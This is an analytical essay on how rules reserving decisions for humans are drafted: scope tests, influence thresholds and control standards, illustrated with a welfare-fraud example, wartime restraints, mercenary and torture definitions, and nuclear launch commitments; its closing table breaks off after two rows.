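# Defining which decisions must stay under human authority

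## The three things a rule about human authority must define

A human-authority norm is a shared expectation that people, not machines, make certain decisions. Candidates include decisions to launch a nuclear weapon, refuse a patient a hospital stay, or stop a family's welfare payments. Some of these norms are written into statutes and treaties, while others are only understandings within a profession, an army or a company. Turning the idea into a rule is hard because the drafter has to say which decisions the rule covers and what a person must do to count as having made one.

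### Norms and laws

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes social norms as informal rules that govern behaviour in groups and are sustained by shared expectations. The entry sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm in a given type of situation because they believe that enough others follow it there and that enough others expect them to follow it too, sometimes under threat of a penalty. Without those beliefs, people have little reason to keep complying.

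A law does not depend on belief in this way. A legislature can enact a law and repeal it within days, and while the law is in force it binds even people who have never heard of it. Nobody has a comparably simple way to change a norm on purpose. A statute may put a human-authority norm into writing, but the norm officials follow can still differ from the statute. If the officials in a benefits office all expect one another to approve the computer's output without checking it, Bicchieri's account suggests that they will go on doing so after parliament tells them to stop, at least until enforcement changes what they expect.

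Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, whose theory the entry also covers, treat accountability as central to norms, which let the members of a group praise and blame one another over some principle. On that view, there must be a person whom others can sensibly hold to account for the decision, and having a human somewhere near it is not enough.

Bicchieri's definition leaves open which situations a norm applies to, calling them "situations of type S". People have to recognise when they are in S for the expectations to apply, and those who would rather not comply have a reason to avoid it. The entry mentions the anthropologist Turnbull's 1972 report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers with strong norms of sharing, who began hunting alone so that nobody would be there to share with. This let them avoid sharing without breaking the norm. People can similarly use a definitional loophole in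 a written rule to continue the practice its drafters had in mind while staying outside its wording.

### Scope, influence and control

*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026), which argues for human dignity as the basis of data law, calls for human oversight of all "consequential decisions" that affect people's rights and well-being. Its examples are decisions about credit, healthcare, employment, criminal justice and essential services. It warns against leaving these "entirely" to automated systems and says humans should keep "final say or review". This broad norm is clear enough as a statement of values, but a bank would quickly have trouble applying it.

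A lender would first have to determine which of its decisions the rule covers. Credit approval is on the rule's list, but a credit limit or an interest rate may matter as much to the borrower. The scope test is the part of a rule that settles this. Decisions that pass it are called consequential decisions, a term each law or policy defines differently.

The word "entirely" might let the bank escape the rule by having an employee glance at each refusal. The influence threshold is how much a machine must contribute to a decision before the rule applies. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a review of bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, found that American state lawmakers debated this part most. The lowest threshold in the review covers any system that "facilitates" a decision, so it applies most widely. A higher one requires the machine's output to be a "substantial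 factor", and the highest requires it to be the "controlling factor". Industry representatives and civil rights groups both disliked the middle wording. Industry representatives also objected that "facilitating" could cover calculators and spreadsheets, while civil rights groups objected that "controlling" would let an organisation avoid the rule by having people rubber-stamp the results.

"Final say or review" is a problem too, because those are different jobs. The control standard is the part of a rule that states what the person must know, do and be able to change. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two jobs most clearly. In one, the process can't produce anything until the person acts. In the other, the process runs by itself, and the person can step in to stop it or change what it produces. An influential scale of automation puts a computer that acts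 if the human approves just one level below a computer that acts unless the human vetoes it in time, as though the second had only slightly more autonomy. Baum and Laux think the human's role changes in kind between those two levels, and they seem right, because if the human is absent, the first computer does nothing while the second carries out every action unchecked.

A person's position in the process does not show whether they are exercising oversight, though. Under their definitions, a mandatory sign-off counts as a gate even when it has become routine, but someone who clicks "approve" every time without judging is not overseeing anything. This is nominal review, meaning human sign-off that does not examine the machine's output and so cannot change it. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that academic papers and suppliers both invoke human oversight but rarely make clear how anyone is to achieve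 it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) is more specific, requiring an overseer to understand the system, have the power to change the outcome, and be motivated enough to keep paying attention. A drafter can write the first two requirements into a control standard fairly easily, but motivation depends on how the employer designs the job.

The three definitions apply in sequence. The control standard covers only decisions that fall within the scope and meet the influence threshold, so even the strictest duty of review has no effect on decisions excluded at either step. Conversely, if a signature satisfies the control standard, even a carefully drafted scope guarantees no more than a signature.

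### Rules, standards and the cost of each

Each definition can be more or less settled in advance, a difference legal theorists usually describe with the terms "rule" and "standard." *Catalogs* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2015) uses the example of speed, where a ban on driving above 55 miles per hour is a rule and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. A driver can check her speedometer to see whether she is following the rule, but a court decides afterwards whether she broke the standard.

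Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the choice as a matter of cost. Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to work out their content beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to comply, and every adjudicator who later judges them, has to work out the content for the case at hand. Put roughly, if W is the cost of writing and *a* the cost of applying the text to one case, then over *n* cases the rule is cheaper when

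*n* > (W_rule − W_standard) / (*a*_standard − *a*_rule).

Suppose that a rule takes 2,000 hours to write and a standard takes 200, and that applying the standard to a case takes half an hour longer. The rule pays for itself after 3,600 cases. An agency with 1,000 cases a month gets there in the fourth month, and for a decision that comes up once in a decade nobody ever gets there. (The sum leaves out the stakes. A very rare decision may still deserve a rule if one wrong guess about the standard would be a catastrophe.)

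Kaplow also expects people to follow a rule more closely than a standard when they can easily find out what the rule requires. The laws of war offer some evidence on the separate, empirical question of whether precisely worded norms also last longer.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is, meaning how finely it separates cases, from when someone supplies that detail, before people act or after. A law can therefore be detailed without being a rule. If a court fills in a duty of "meaningful review" with a dozen factors at trial, the duty becomes very detailed, but it is still a standard because the court supplied the detail after people acted.

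Rules set in advance fit some cases badly. A rule is under-inclusive when it fails to cover conduct it should cover, and over-inclusive when it covers conduct the law should have left alone. The 55-mile limit is both, because it lets off a dangerous driver who stays at 50 and penalises a careful one who is rushing a sick relative to hospital. Parchomovsky and Stein think some misfit is unavoidable in any rule, but that a bright-line rule is often still the best available option. A rule that a person must approve every stop of a welfare payment is over-inclusive when a claimant has written in to say that she has found work and wants the payments to end, and under-inclusive when the computer cuts a payment to one euro without stopping it.

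### Five ways to draft

Drafters of human-authority rules mostly use five techniques, often several at once. One is the bright line, which forbids a specific act or reserves it for people, whatever the circumstances, as in "only a person may terminate a benefit". A bright line is easy to apply and a breach is easy to spot, but it can miss a similar act that achieves nearly the same thing.

A domain list is a scope test that names the fields of life a rule covers. In the bills that Rice and colleagues reviewed, the list almost always includes education, employment, housing, lending, essential government services, healthcare, insurance and legal services. A closed list goes out of date. Parchomovsky and Stein describe a remedy they call a catalog, which is a list with an open end, such as a ban on leaving "an unattended dog, cat, or another pet" in a parked vehicle. A court can extend that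 ban to a hamster but not to an alligator, because people do not ordinarily keep alligators as household pets, and it cannot excuse anyone who leaves a dog. A domain list that ended in "and similar decisions" would give courts about the same discretion.

An effects test is based on how seriously the decision affects the person concerned, and a common wording is "legal or similarly significant" effects. It can cover harms that nobody foresaw when drawing up a list. But somebody has to judge what is significant, often case by case, and the same decision may meet the test for one person but not for another. Nearly all the proposals in the review by Rice and colleagues combine an effects test with a domain list.

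An impact score grades a system by questionnaire and attaches duties to each grade. In *When Not to Automate* (2026), a protocol for organisations deciding which tasks to leave with people, the assessor rates the need for expert judgment from 1 to 5, enters the share of cases that are exceptions, rates the impact of an error as "low", "medium", "high" or "critical", and estimates the cost in euros of reversing the automation. The assessor also records whether regulation already requires a human in the loop, so the score depends partly on that regulation's scope test. An organisation can get a score before the system handles any cases, but the result depends heavily on who fills in the form.

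A process standard governs how people make the decision (who reviews, with what information and what power) but does not define which decisions it covers. It is a way of drafting the control standard, so it needs a scope test from one of the other techniques. Despite its name, it can contain rules in Kaplow's sense, such as "ten minutes with the open file", as well as standards, such as "meaningful review".

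### A thousand benefit claims

Suppose a welfare agency runs a fraud model over its claims, and the model flags 1,000 of them. The payment system stops all 1,000 payments overnight. In the morning, one clerk confirms the flags at 20 seconds each, which takes her a little over five and a half hours. Of the 1,000 flags, 100 are wrong, and she confirms those too. Whether a human decided to stop these payments depends on how the rule is drafted.

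The first thing a rule must define is its scope. Under the bright line "only a person may terminate a benefit", the machine's overnight stop is a suspension and falls outside the rule. Termination follows the clerk's confirmation, so a human decided all 1,000 cases. Under a domain list that covers any decision about government benefits, the overnight stop counts as a decision, and no human made it in any of the 1,000 cases. An effects test splits the batch. If 300 claimants had a payment due that morning and needed it for rent, the stop hurt them before the clerk started work. If the other 700 had nothing due for a fortnight, her confirmation was the first event with any serious effect on them. An impact score gives one grade to the whole system, and an agency that rates its errors as easy to reverse, because it can always pay arrears, may end up with very light duties.

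We can consider the finding of fraud separately from the overnight stop and assume that it has no legal force until the clerk confirms it. A rule that applies only to decisions a machine makes alone would then cover none of the findings, because she confirms each one. Whether "controlling factor" covers them is arguable. She agreed with the model 1,000 times out of 1,000, which looks like control, but the agency will reply that she was free to disagree. "Substantial factor" very probably covers the findings. "Facilitating" certainly does, and may also cover the software that sorts her queue.

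The answer also depends on the control standard. In Baum and Laux's terms, the same click makes the clerk a gate for the fraud finding but only a switch for the payment. If the rule requires a recorded approval, she made 1,000 decisions. If it requires that she be able to understand and override the model, the answer depends on her screen and her authority. A bare score with a "confirm" button fails, but a list of reasons with a working "reverse" button might pass, even at 20 seconds a claim. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models the oversight duty in the European Union's AI Act, calls this second requirement a capability standard and warns that a regulator can verify it no better than a client can. A person who is able to override the model may also still defer to it, a habit called automation bias. The paper cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans in which this bias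 caused 45.5 per cent of the errors made with AI help.

A rule could instead require ten minutes with each file. One clerk would need about 167 hours, or 22 working days, which is thirty times as long as the review takes now. Or the agency could have the clerk spend her existing five and a half hours properly reading 33 files chosen at random. She would expect to find about three wrong flags, enough to suspect that roughly one in ten is wrong and to have someone halt the model. Baum and Laux hold that a well-prepared switch of this sort may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. But no human would look at the other 967 claims, which will be unacceptable to anyone who thinks each claimant is owed a human decision.

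Three versions of the rule, each with one soft part, show how a gap in one definition empties the other two.

| Soft part | Scope test | Influence threshold | Control standard | What the agency must change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Terminating a benefit | Machine facilitates the decision | Ten minutes with the file | Nothing, if it leaves payments suspended and never formally terminates them |
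| Influence | Any stop of payment | Machine decides alone | Ten minutes with the file | The clerk clicks before payments stop |
| Control | Any stop of payment | Machine facilitates the decision | A recorded approval | The clerk clicks before payments stop |

The 100 wrongly flagged people lose their money under either the soft influence threshold or the soft control standard. Under the soft threshold, moving the clicks forward by a day takes the claims outside the rule, so the ten-minute review never applies to them. Under the soft standard, the claims stay inside the rule, but the clicks satisfy it.

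## Do precise norms last longer? Evidence from the laws of war

The welfare agency could keep its practice because one part of each rule was soft. Scholars of international relations make the related claim that a norm with clear terms lasts longer and holds up better under pressure than a vague one. The laws of war offer a way to check this, because states have been writing them down since the nineteenth century, some in a single sentence and others in many clauses, and wars have strained most of them.

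### The case for precision

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), an influential review of research on norms between states, reports the claim that clear and specific norms are more likely to be effective than ambiguous and complex ones. The review lists this as a hypothesis for others to test. Rival hypotheses are that norms may do better if they have already survived many challenges, if successful states promote them, or if they prohibit bodily harm to vulnerable people.

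Other writers had given reasons to expect clarity to matter. The lawyer Thomas Franck, in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), used "determinacy" to mean how clearly a text states what it requires. He thought that a determinate rule puts more pressure on states to comply, because a government that breaks one has trouble passing off what it did as something else. Abram and Antonia Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), argued that states often break treaties without intending to cheat, and that ambiguous language is one of the main causes, since two governments can read the same clause in good faith and act differently. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), treated precision as one of three dimensions that determine how law-like an international arrangement is, along with how strongly it binds and whether a third party such as a court interprets it.

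However, a rule can be precise either because it is short, like a ban on all gas, or because it spells out many conditions, like a tax code. Franck called the first kind "idiot rules" and the second "sophist rules". An idiot rule is easy to grasp but sometimes gives absurd results, while a sophist rule fits more situations but needs somebody with authority to interpret it. The Chayeses made a similar point about the American tax code, whose precision creates loopholes that somebody has to keep closing.

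### Three restraints in the Second World War

The best-known test of these ideas is *Which Norms Matter?* (Legro, 1997). Legro treated a norm's robustness as a combination of specificity (how clear its guidelines are to the people they address), durability (how long it has been in force and how well it has withstood challenges) and concordance (how widely governments endorse it in treaties and diplomacy). If norms drive behaviour, the more robust ones should hold better once a war starts.

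Legro studied three forms of warfare that governments between the wars had singled out as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets, and poison gas. These cases compare well because, as Legro (1994) pointed out in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, governments wanted all three limits to hold when the war began, even though they thought all three weapons militarily significant.

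The texts behind the limits differed in how precise they were. The London Protocol of 1936 set out almost step by step what a submarine commander had to do. Unless a merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search, he could not sink it before putting the passengers, the crew and the ship's papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats did not count as a place of safety unless the sea was calm enough and land or another ship was near. Bombing had no comparable rules, because governments never adopted the ones that a commission of jurists had drafted for air warfare in 1923, and they disagreed about what a military target was. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war in a single sentence.

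| Restraint | Main text in 1939 | Wording | What happened in the war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | London Protocol, 1936 | Detailed, with conditions and exceptions | Broke down soon after fighting began |
| Bombing of non-military targets | No treaty on air warfare in force | Vague about what counts as a military target | Held at first, then gave way to large-scale bombing |
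| Poison gas | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Short and nearly unconditional | Britain and Germany never used it against each other |

The submarine rules broke down first, although on wording alone they should have held about as well as the gas rule, and bombing should have escalated first. The submarine rules also had wider support from governments than the gas rule. Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States had all accepted them, while neither Japan nor the United States had ratified the Geneva Protocol. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, apparently because its commander took her for an armed cruiser. Within a year Germany had lifted nearly all restrictions in the waters around Britain, and in December 1941 the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl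 Harbor.

One weakness of the protocol was that it described the commander's duties in detail but did not define a merchant ship. Britain was arming its merchant ships and telling them to report submarines by radio, which made it unclear whether the protocol covered them. The Nuremberg tribunal later declined to hold Admiral Karl Dönitz guilty over attacks on British armed merchant ships, although it found that he had violated the protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning.

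Legro concluded that the cultures of military organisations, meaning their beliefs about the best way to fight, explained which restraints held better than the robustness of the norms did. This explanation has little to do with wording. His 1994 article shows how it works, using accidents and unintended incidents between Britain and Germany. If a form of warfare suits the way a service likes to fight, its officers blame the enemy for an incident, encourage propaganda about it and stress the advantages of escalating. If it is alien to them, they play the incident down, accept that it was an accident whatever the evidence, and try to reassure the other side.

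The argument is meant to explain why some incidents led to escalation and others did not. Britain's air force had built its identity around strategic bombing, and when German aircraft hit London in August 1940, probably by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin the next night. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari blew up an American ship carrying mustard gas. The gas killed dozens of people, but no gas war followed. Legro also tested the cultural account against three others and found that all three predicted events poorly. They were Clausewitz's view that chance events in war are unpredictable; the security dilemma, in which each side's fear of the other drives both to strike first; and the standard theory of organisations, which predicts that every military will favour the offensive and resist limits.

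Legro concluded that norms matter, though often less than their proponents have argued and not always in the ways they have argued. It is also hard to treat culture and norms as rival causes, because a norm can work by shaping a culture. Officers may have neglected gas partly because of its stigma. Finnemore and Sikkink see professional training as one of the main ways in which people absorb norms, to the point where they hardly think about whether to comply. Either way, Legro's finding counts against relying on drafting alone to protect human authority.

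### Why armies left gas unused

The first version of the ban on gas failed because it precisely specified one delivery method, which left a loophole for others. In the Hague Declaration of 1899, states promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. In 1915 German troops opened cylinders of chlorine in their trenches and let the wind carry the gas. *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, an online teaching text on non-proliferation, describes this as circumventing the prohibition, since no projectile delivered the gas.

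Later drafters moved the definition away from the means of delivery. The 1925 Protocol covered poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers any toxic chemical unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The Convention lists specific chemicals to support inspections, but the ban also covers unlisted ones. It therefore covered the chlorine that international inspectors concluded Syria's air force had dropped on towns, even though chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical. The wording that closed the loophole is broader than the 1899 wording and, in one sense, less precise, because it depends on what the user intends.

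Wording does not fully explain the restraint of the Second World War either. Most states had joined the Geneva Protocol with a reservation that released them from it towards any power that broke it, so the ban became a promise not to use gas first. Fear of retaliation could then explain why Britain and Germany held back. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, in a chapter of *The Culture of National Security*, reply that armies also refrained when nobody could retaliate in kind, such as the French in Algeria and the United States against Japan. The American case is especially strong evidence because the United States was not a party to the Protocol. Legro remarks that the Allies found it acceptable to burn Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some regarded gas as illegitimate for the same task.

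Commanders may also have often preferred other weapons for practical reasons, without thinking about law or stigma. Gas drifts, slows down the army that uses it, and does less harm to troops with masks. Crediting the norm with every battle in which nobody used gas would therefore be a mistake.

The norm that states followed was also narrower than the treaty's text. An essay in War on the Rocks describes Price's account, in which the ban owed its support to a belief that gas especially threatened civilians, and also rested from the beginning on a division between "civilized" and "uncivilized" parts of the world. Inhibitions were weaker in places that Europeans considered "uncivilized", and other states reacted less when someone used gas there. Italy, which had ratified the Protocol, gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936. The treaty contains no exception for such places. The states involved applied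 their own unwritten limit on where the ban applied, and more precise drafting would not have removed it.

Morrow (2009) studied a wider range of wars in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* and found that states mostly kept the treaties on chemical weapons, mostly broke the limits on targeting civilians, and had a mixed record on prisoners. The contrast between gas and civilians fits the view that states are more likely to keep clear rules. The prisoner rules fit it less well, because they are among the most detailed in the laws of war (the 1929 convention on prisoners has 97 articles). Commanders' control over the act may matter more than the clarity of the rule, since a gas attack needs stocks, trained units and normally an order from high up, whereas a single soldier can shoot a prisoner.

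### The mercenary who meets six conditions

The rule on mercenaries shows what can go wrong with an elaborate definition. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, denies mercenaries the right to be treated as combatants or prisoners of war, so a state that captures one may prosecute him simply for having fought. Under Article 47, a person is a mercenary only if all six of these conditions hold:

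1. Someone recruited him specially to fight in an armed conflict.
2. He takes a direct part in the hostilities.
3. His main motive is private gain, and a party to the conflict has promised him substantially more than it gives its own soldiers of similar rank and function.
4. He is neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory that a party controls.
5. He does not belong to the armed forces of a party.
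6. No state outside the conflict has sent him on official duty as a member of its own forces.

A government at war that hires a foreign pilot to fly bombing missions can keep him outside the definition of a mercenary in several ways. If it enlists him in its air force, he does not meet the fifth condition. If it grants him residence, he does not meet the fourth. If it pays him what it pays its own pilots, he does not meet the third, and even if it pays him ten times as much, a prosecutor has to prove that he did not come mainly for the cause. He flies the same missions in every case. The historian Geoffrey Best remarked on how easily a mercenary could get himself excluded from the definition.

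Part of the trouble is that a person must meet all six conditions, and each added condition usually narrows the definition and can never widen it. Suppose that each condition holds for 70 per cent of the people whom an ordinary observer would call mercenaries, independently of the others. All six then hold for 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, of them. The real conditions are not independent, so this number is only an illustration.

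Percy (2007), in *Mercenaries*, traces the flaws in the law on mercenaries to the norm itself, which she regards as strong. She rejects the common explanation that states wrote a weak law on purpose or didn't care enough to write a strong one. People objected to mercenaries because they fought for money and had no proper tie to the cause, and the drafters tried to put this objection into the text. But motive and attachment are hard to prove and easy to alter. A shorter rule, such as a ban on fighting for pay in a foreign war, would have been much harder to evade, but it would also have covered the French Foreign Legion and Britain's Gurkhas, which France and Britain had no intention of giving up.

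The norm's later history supports both sides of the argument about precision. Petersohn (2021), in *The anti-mercenary norm and the market for combat force*, reports that a market in combat services has grown since 2013 even though the norm against them still stands, unrevised. In his account, no one designed this market; it emerged because the best strategy was compliance for some actors and violation for others. A definition that almost nobody meets presumably made the norm easier to violate, though a market might have grown under a better definition too.

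The lesson for human-authority rules is that a definition is easier to evade when it requires several conditions to be met together. For example, a law could define an automated decision as one that a machine makes alone, about an individual, using personal data, with a final and serious effect. Each condition sounds reasonable, but an organisation could avoid the law by ensuring that its decisions don't meet one of them.

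### Redefining "severe pain"

Even a rule with no exceptions depends on the meaning of its words. The United Nations Convention against Torture of 1984 allows no exceptions, even in war, and defines torture partly by the "severe pain or suffering" that an official intentionally inflicts. American criminal law uses similar words. On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind most of the executive branch, sent the White House a memorandum signed by Jay Bybee on what "severe" means.

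The memorandum accepted that torture was a crime but argued that physical pain was severe only if it matched the pain of a serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". It took this wording from statutes on health benefits, which use "severe pain" to help define a medical emergency. It also argued that mental suffering counted as torture only if it resulted in harm lasting months or even years. A second memorandum of the same date approved interrogation techniques, including waterboarding, for a particular prisoner.

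In a narrow sense, this made the ban more precise. Interrogators now had a definition of "severe", but it permitted nearly everything they were likely to want to do. Greater precision strengthens a norm only if the people who define its terms want the norm to work. In this case, lawyers for the government that planned the interrogations wrote the definition in secret, and no court reviewed it before the interrogators relied on it.

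The Justice Department withdrew the memorandum in 2004, after it leaked, and published a replacement that rejected the old definition. In a footnote, the department said its earlier opinions on particular techniques would have reached the same conclusions under the new one, so changing the definition of "severe" made little difference in practice. Congress and later President Obama instead limited interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. Because the manual is a closed list, an official who wants to use another method has to change the list. The list can still permit too much, but the limit no longer depends on how an official interprets the word "severe".

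### When vagueness helps a norm

In *Rethinking the Life Cycles of International Norms* (2012), Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True argue that the norms that spread across the international system tend to be vague, because different groups can then fill in the content and use the norm for their own purposes. A government can sign up before it has worked out what the norm will require, and activists can press for a more demanding reading later. Krook and True studied how the United Nations promoted gender equality, including "gender mainstreaming", the idea that governments should consider how every policy affects women and men.

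Precise norms can still spread. The ban on anti-personnel land mines is about as clear-cut as a norm can be, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count about 60 states supported it in May 1997 and 124 had joined the treaty by that December. The United States refused to join but felt obliged to explain why it needed mines in Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as evidence that it recognised the norm. Vague norms can also fail. *Norms*, an encyclopedia entry (Dal Mastio and Panizza, 2026), cites research on China's attempt to promote state control of the internet as an international norm. The attempt made little progress, partly because the Chinese debate never produced a coherent alternative to foreign approaches.

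Vagueness may help most when a norm has to adapt. In a 2016 article on the death of norms, Panke and Petersohn used six case studies from international security to examine what happens when states challenge a norm. They found that when the challengers are stronger than the defenders, the outcome depends on how precise the norm is and how stable its surroundings are. If circumstances change, a vague norm can be reinterpreted to fit them, but a precise one cannot.

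The submarine rules required submarines to behave like surface warships, which had long stopped and searched merchant vessels. A submarine had no room for a captured crew, and on the surface a single gun could sink it. Once merchant ships carried guns and radios, a commander who obeyed the protocol risked his boat each time, and the text was too exact to allow a safer interpretation. But a flexible norm can survive new technology and still lose most of its force. If officials can stretch "meaningful review" to cover a 20-second glance at a computer's output, the norm has lasted only because it now requires very little.

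### Disputes over application and disputes over validity

Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann have studied whether that sort of stretching destroys a norm. They distinguish disputes over application, in which people accept the norm but argue about whether it covers a case or what it requires there, from disputes over validity, in which somebody denies that the norm should bind anyone. They found that disputes over application do less damage and may even strengthen a norm, since everyone involved keeps affirming it.

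Their evidence consists of case histories, including that of the responsibility to protect, the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. Dal Mastio and Panizza list the signs that the two look for: acceptance in treaties and debate, other parties' reactions to violations, compliance, and incorporation into institutions. This is careful qualitative work, but the researcher has to judge the type of each dispute, and states have a reason to blur the difference, because a government that wants to get rid of a norm will often find it easier to say that the norm doesn't apply.

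The torture memorandum fits this description well, since in form it concerned only how the ban applied. The ban remained accepted, outsiders reacted fiercely once the text was public, and American rules on interrogation eventually became stricter, all of which supports Deitelhoff and Zimmermann. But compliance collapsed in the meantime, and the norm's long-term strength did not help the people the CIA was interrogating. Challenges to human authority will mostly concern application too. Agencies will rarely announce that machines should decide who gets benefits, and will instead say that a clerk who clicks "confirm" has made the decision.

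Researchers also disagree about how much power matters. Dal Mastio and Panizza report that Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found that a norm's endurance depends less on the strength of its challengers than on how deeply institutions have absorbed it and on the type of dispute. Panke and Petersohn treat the relative strength of challengers and defenders as central. Researchers may also disagree about which norms have died. *Why norms rarely die* notes that scholars have pronounced the norms against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare dead or dying, and argues that none of them is. It says that compliance rises and falls, interpretations shift, and actors add exceptions or extend a norm to new conduct, all without the norm dying. On that view, the 2002 memorandum was a temporary setback for the torture ban, but a scholar who looks mainly at conduct may see it as the start of the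 ban's decline.

### Few cases and many causes

Even if Legro had found that the most specific of the three norms held best and the least specific held worst, that order would come up by chance one time in six. A mismatch is more informative, because the failure of the submarine rules refutes the claim that detailed wording guarantees compliance. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that clear wording helps when other things are equal, since submarines, bombers and gas also differed in their military value, in how well they suited the services that would use them, and in how easily one accident could start a cycle of retaliation.

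The strength of a norm can also affect how precisely states write it down. States may write precise rules where they already agree, so the rules appear to produce compliance that would have happened anyway. Or they may write precise rules where they expect cheating, so precise rules appear more likely to fail. Percy's account of mercenary law describes a norm shaping its text, while most of the theory addresses the opposite effect.

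Evidence from outside war runs into the same difficulty. Dal Mastio and Panizza describe research on the norm against plastic microbeads, a narrow ban on one ingredient that spread quickly around the world. But scientists agreed about the harm, activists campaigned, and companies could replace the beads cheaply, so the narrow wording does not fully explain the norm's spread. In a study they cite that bears more directly on the question, Towns and Rumelili argue that norms with a fixed benchmark tend to foster compliance, while norms that rank states by relative performance are more likely to provoke resistance. A fixed benchmark is usually clearer than a ranking, but it also avoids humiliating the states that would rank last.

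Comparing versions of the same rule removes some of these differences. The 1899 gas ban failed to prevent the use of chlorine released from cylinders, but the 1993 definition covers chlorine however it is delivered. In 2002, American interrogators worked under a rule that depended on an adjective whose meaning was disputed, and later they were given a list of permitted methods. In both cases the new wording closed a particular loophole, which is good evidence that drafting affects how people can evade a norm. It is weaker evidence about how long the norm will last, because public opinion, the law and the politics had also changed by the time anyone rewrote the text.

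## Nuclear launch: one decision reserved for humans

The narrowest human-authority norm that governments have tried to write down covers only the launch of a nuclear weapon. Only nine states could break it, and nobody disputes that the decision is consequential, so drafters don't need a list of domains or a test of effects to define what it covers. But the launch order comes late in a longer process. Satellites and radars detect what may be missiles, and software and duty officers assess the signals. Planners present options to the leader, who chooses, and crews check that the order is genuine and carry it out. Specialists call this whole system nuclear command, control and communications. Governments have promised human control over different parts of it.

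### What each government promised

In the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the order itself to the warning and advice that precede it. But the commitment covers only "critical" actions, and the sentence doesn't specify which actions those are or what the person in the loop has to do.

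France and Britain use nearly the same words, which they first published in a 2022 joint paper with the United States. They promise "human control and involvement" for the actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions". "Control" is a little more demanding than having a human in the loop, since a person can be in the loop without being able to change the outcome.

Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not mention informing or executing that decision.

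A month later the United States enacted its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This protects the steps after the President has decided, such as a crew turning its keys. The same section supports using AI before that decision, to strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, gives the same interpretation in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, saying that AI may be used in early warning while final authorisation stays with people.

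The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025), a resolution that is not legally binding, has the broadest wording. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the entire nuclear command, control and communications system, whether or not it contains AI. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies stating that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

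A bill that Senator Slotkin's office (2026) published in March 2026 would bar the US Defense Department from using AI for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The accompanying *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes a somewhat different aim, keeping the launch decision solely with the Commander in Chief. A ban on using AI to execute a launch does not obviously stop a machine from making the decision and passing it to a person to carry out. In June a Senate committee addressed the decision itself in its draft defence act for fiscal year 2027, which prohibits the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Gillibrand had proposed in a separate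 bill. Congress had yet to negotiate a final act in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

The latest understanding between the United States and China has a wider scope and looser terms. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Taken literally, the first statement means that AI makes the decision and a person is involved in some way, but it would be unfair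 to read an interview as closely as a treaty.

There is no agreed text, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. In the Chinese state news agency's version, which appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. He had used much the same phrase in Washington in September, when the two governments set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side has explained how the agreement will work in practice.

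| Wording | Decision to launch | Carrying out the order | Warning and assessment | Options shown to the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Covered | Covered | Covered if "critical" | Covered if "critical" |
| France and Britain | Covered | Covered | Covered if "critical" | Covered if "critical" |
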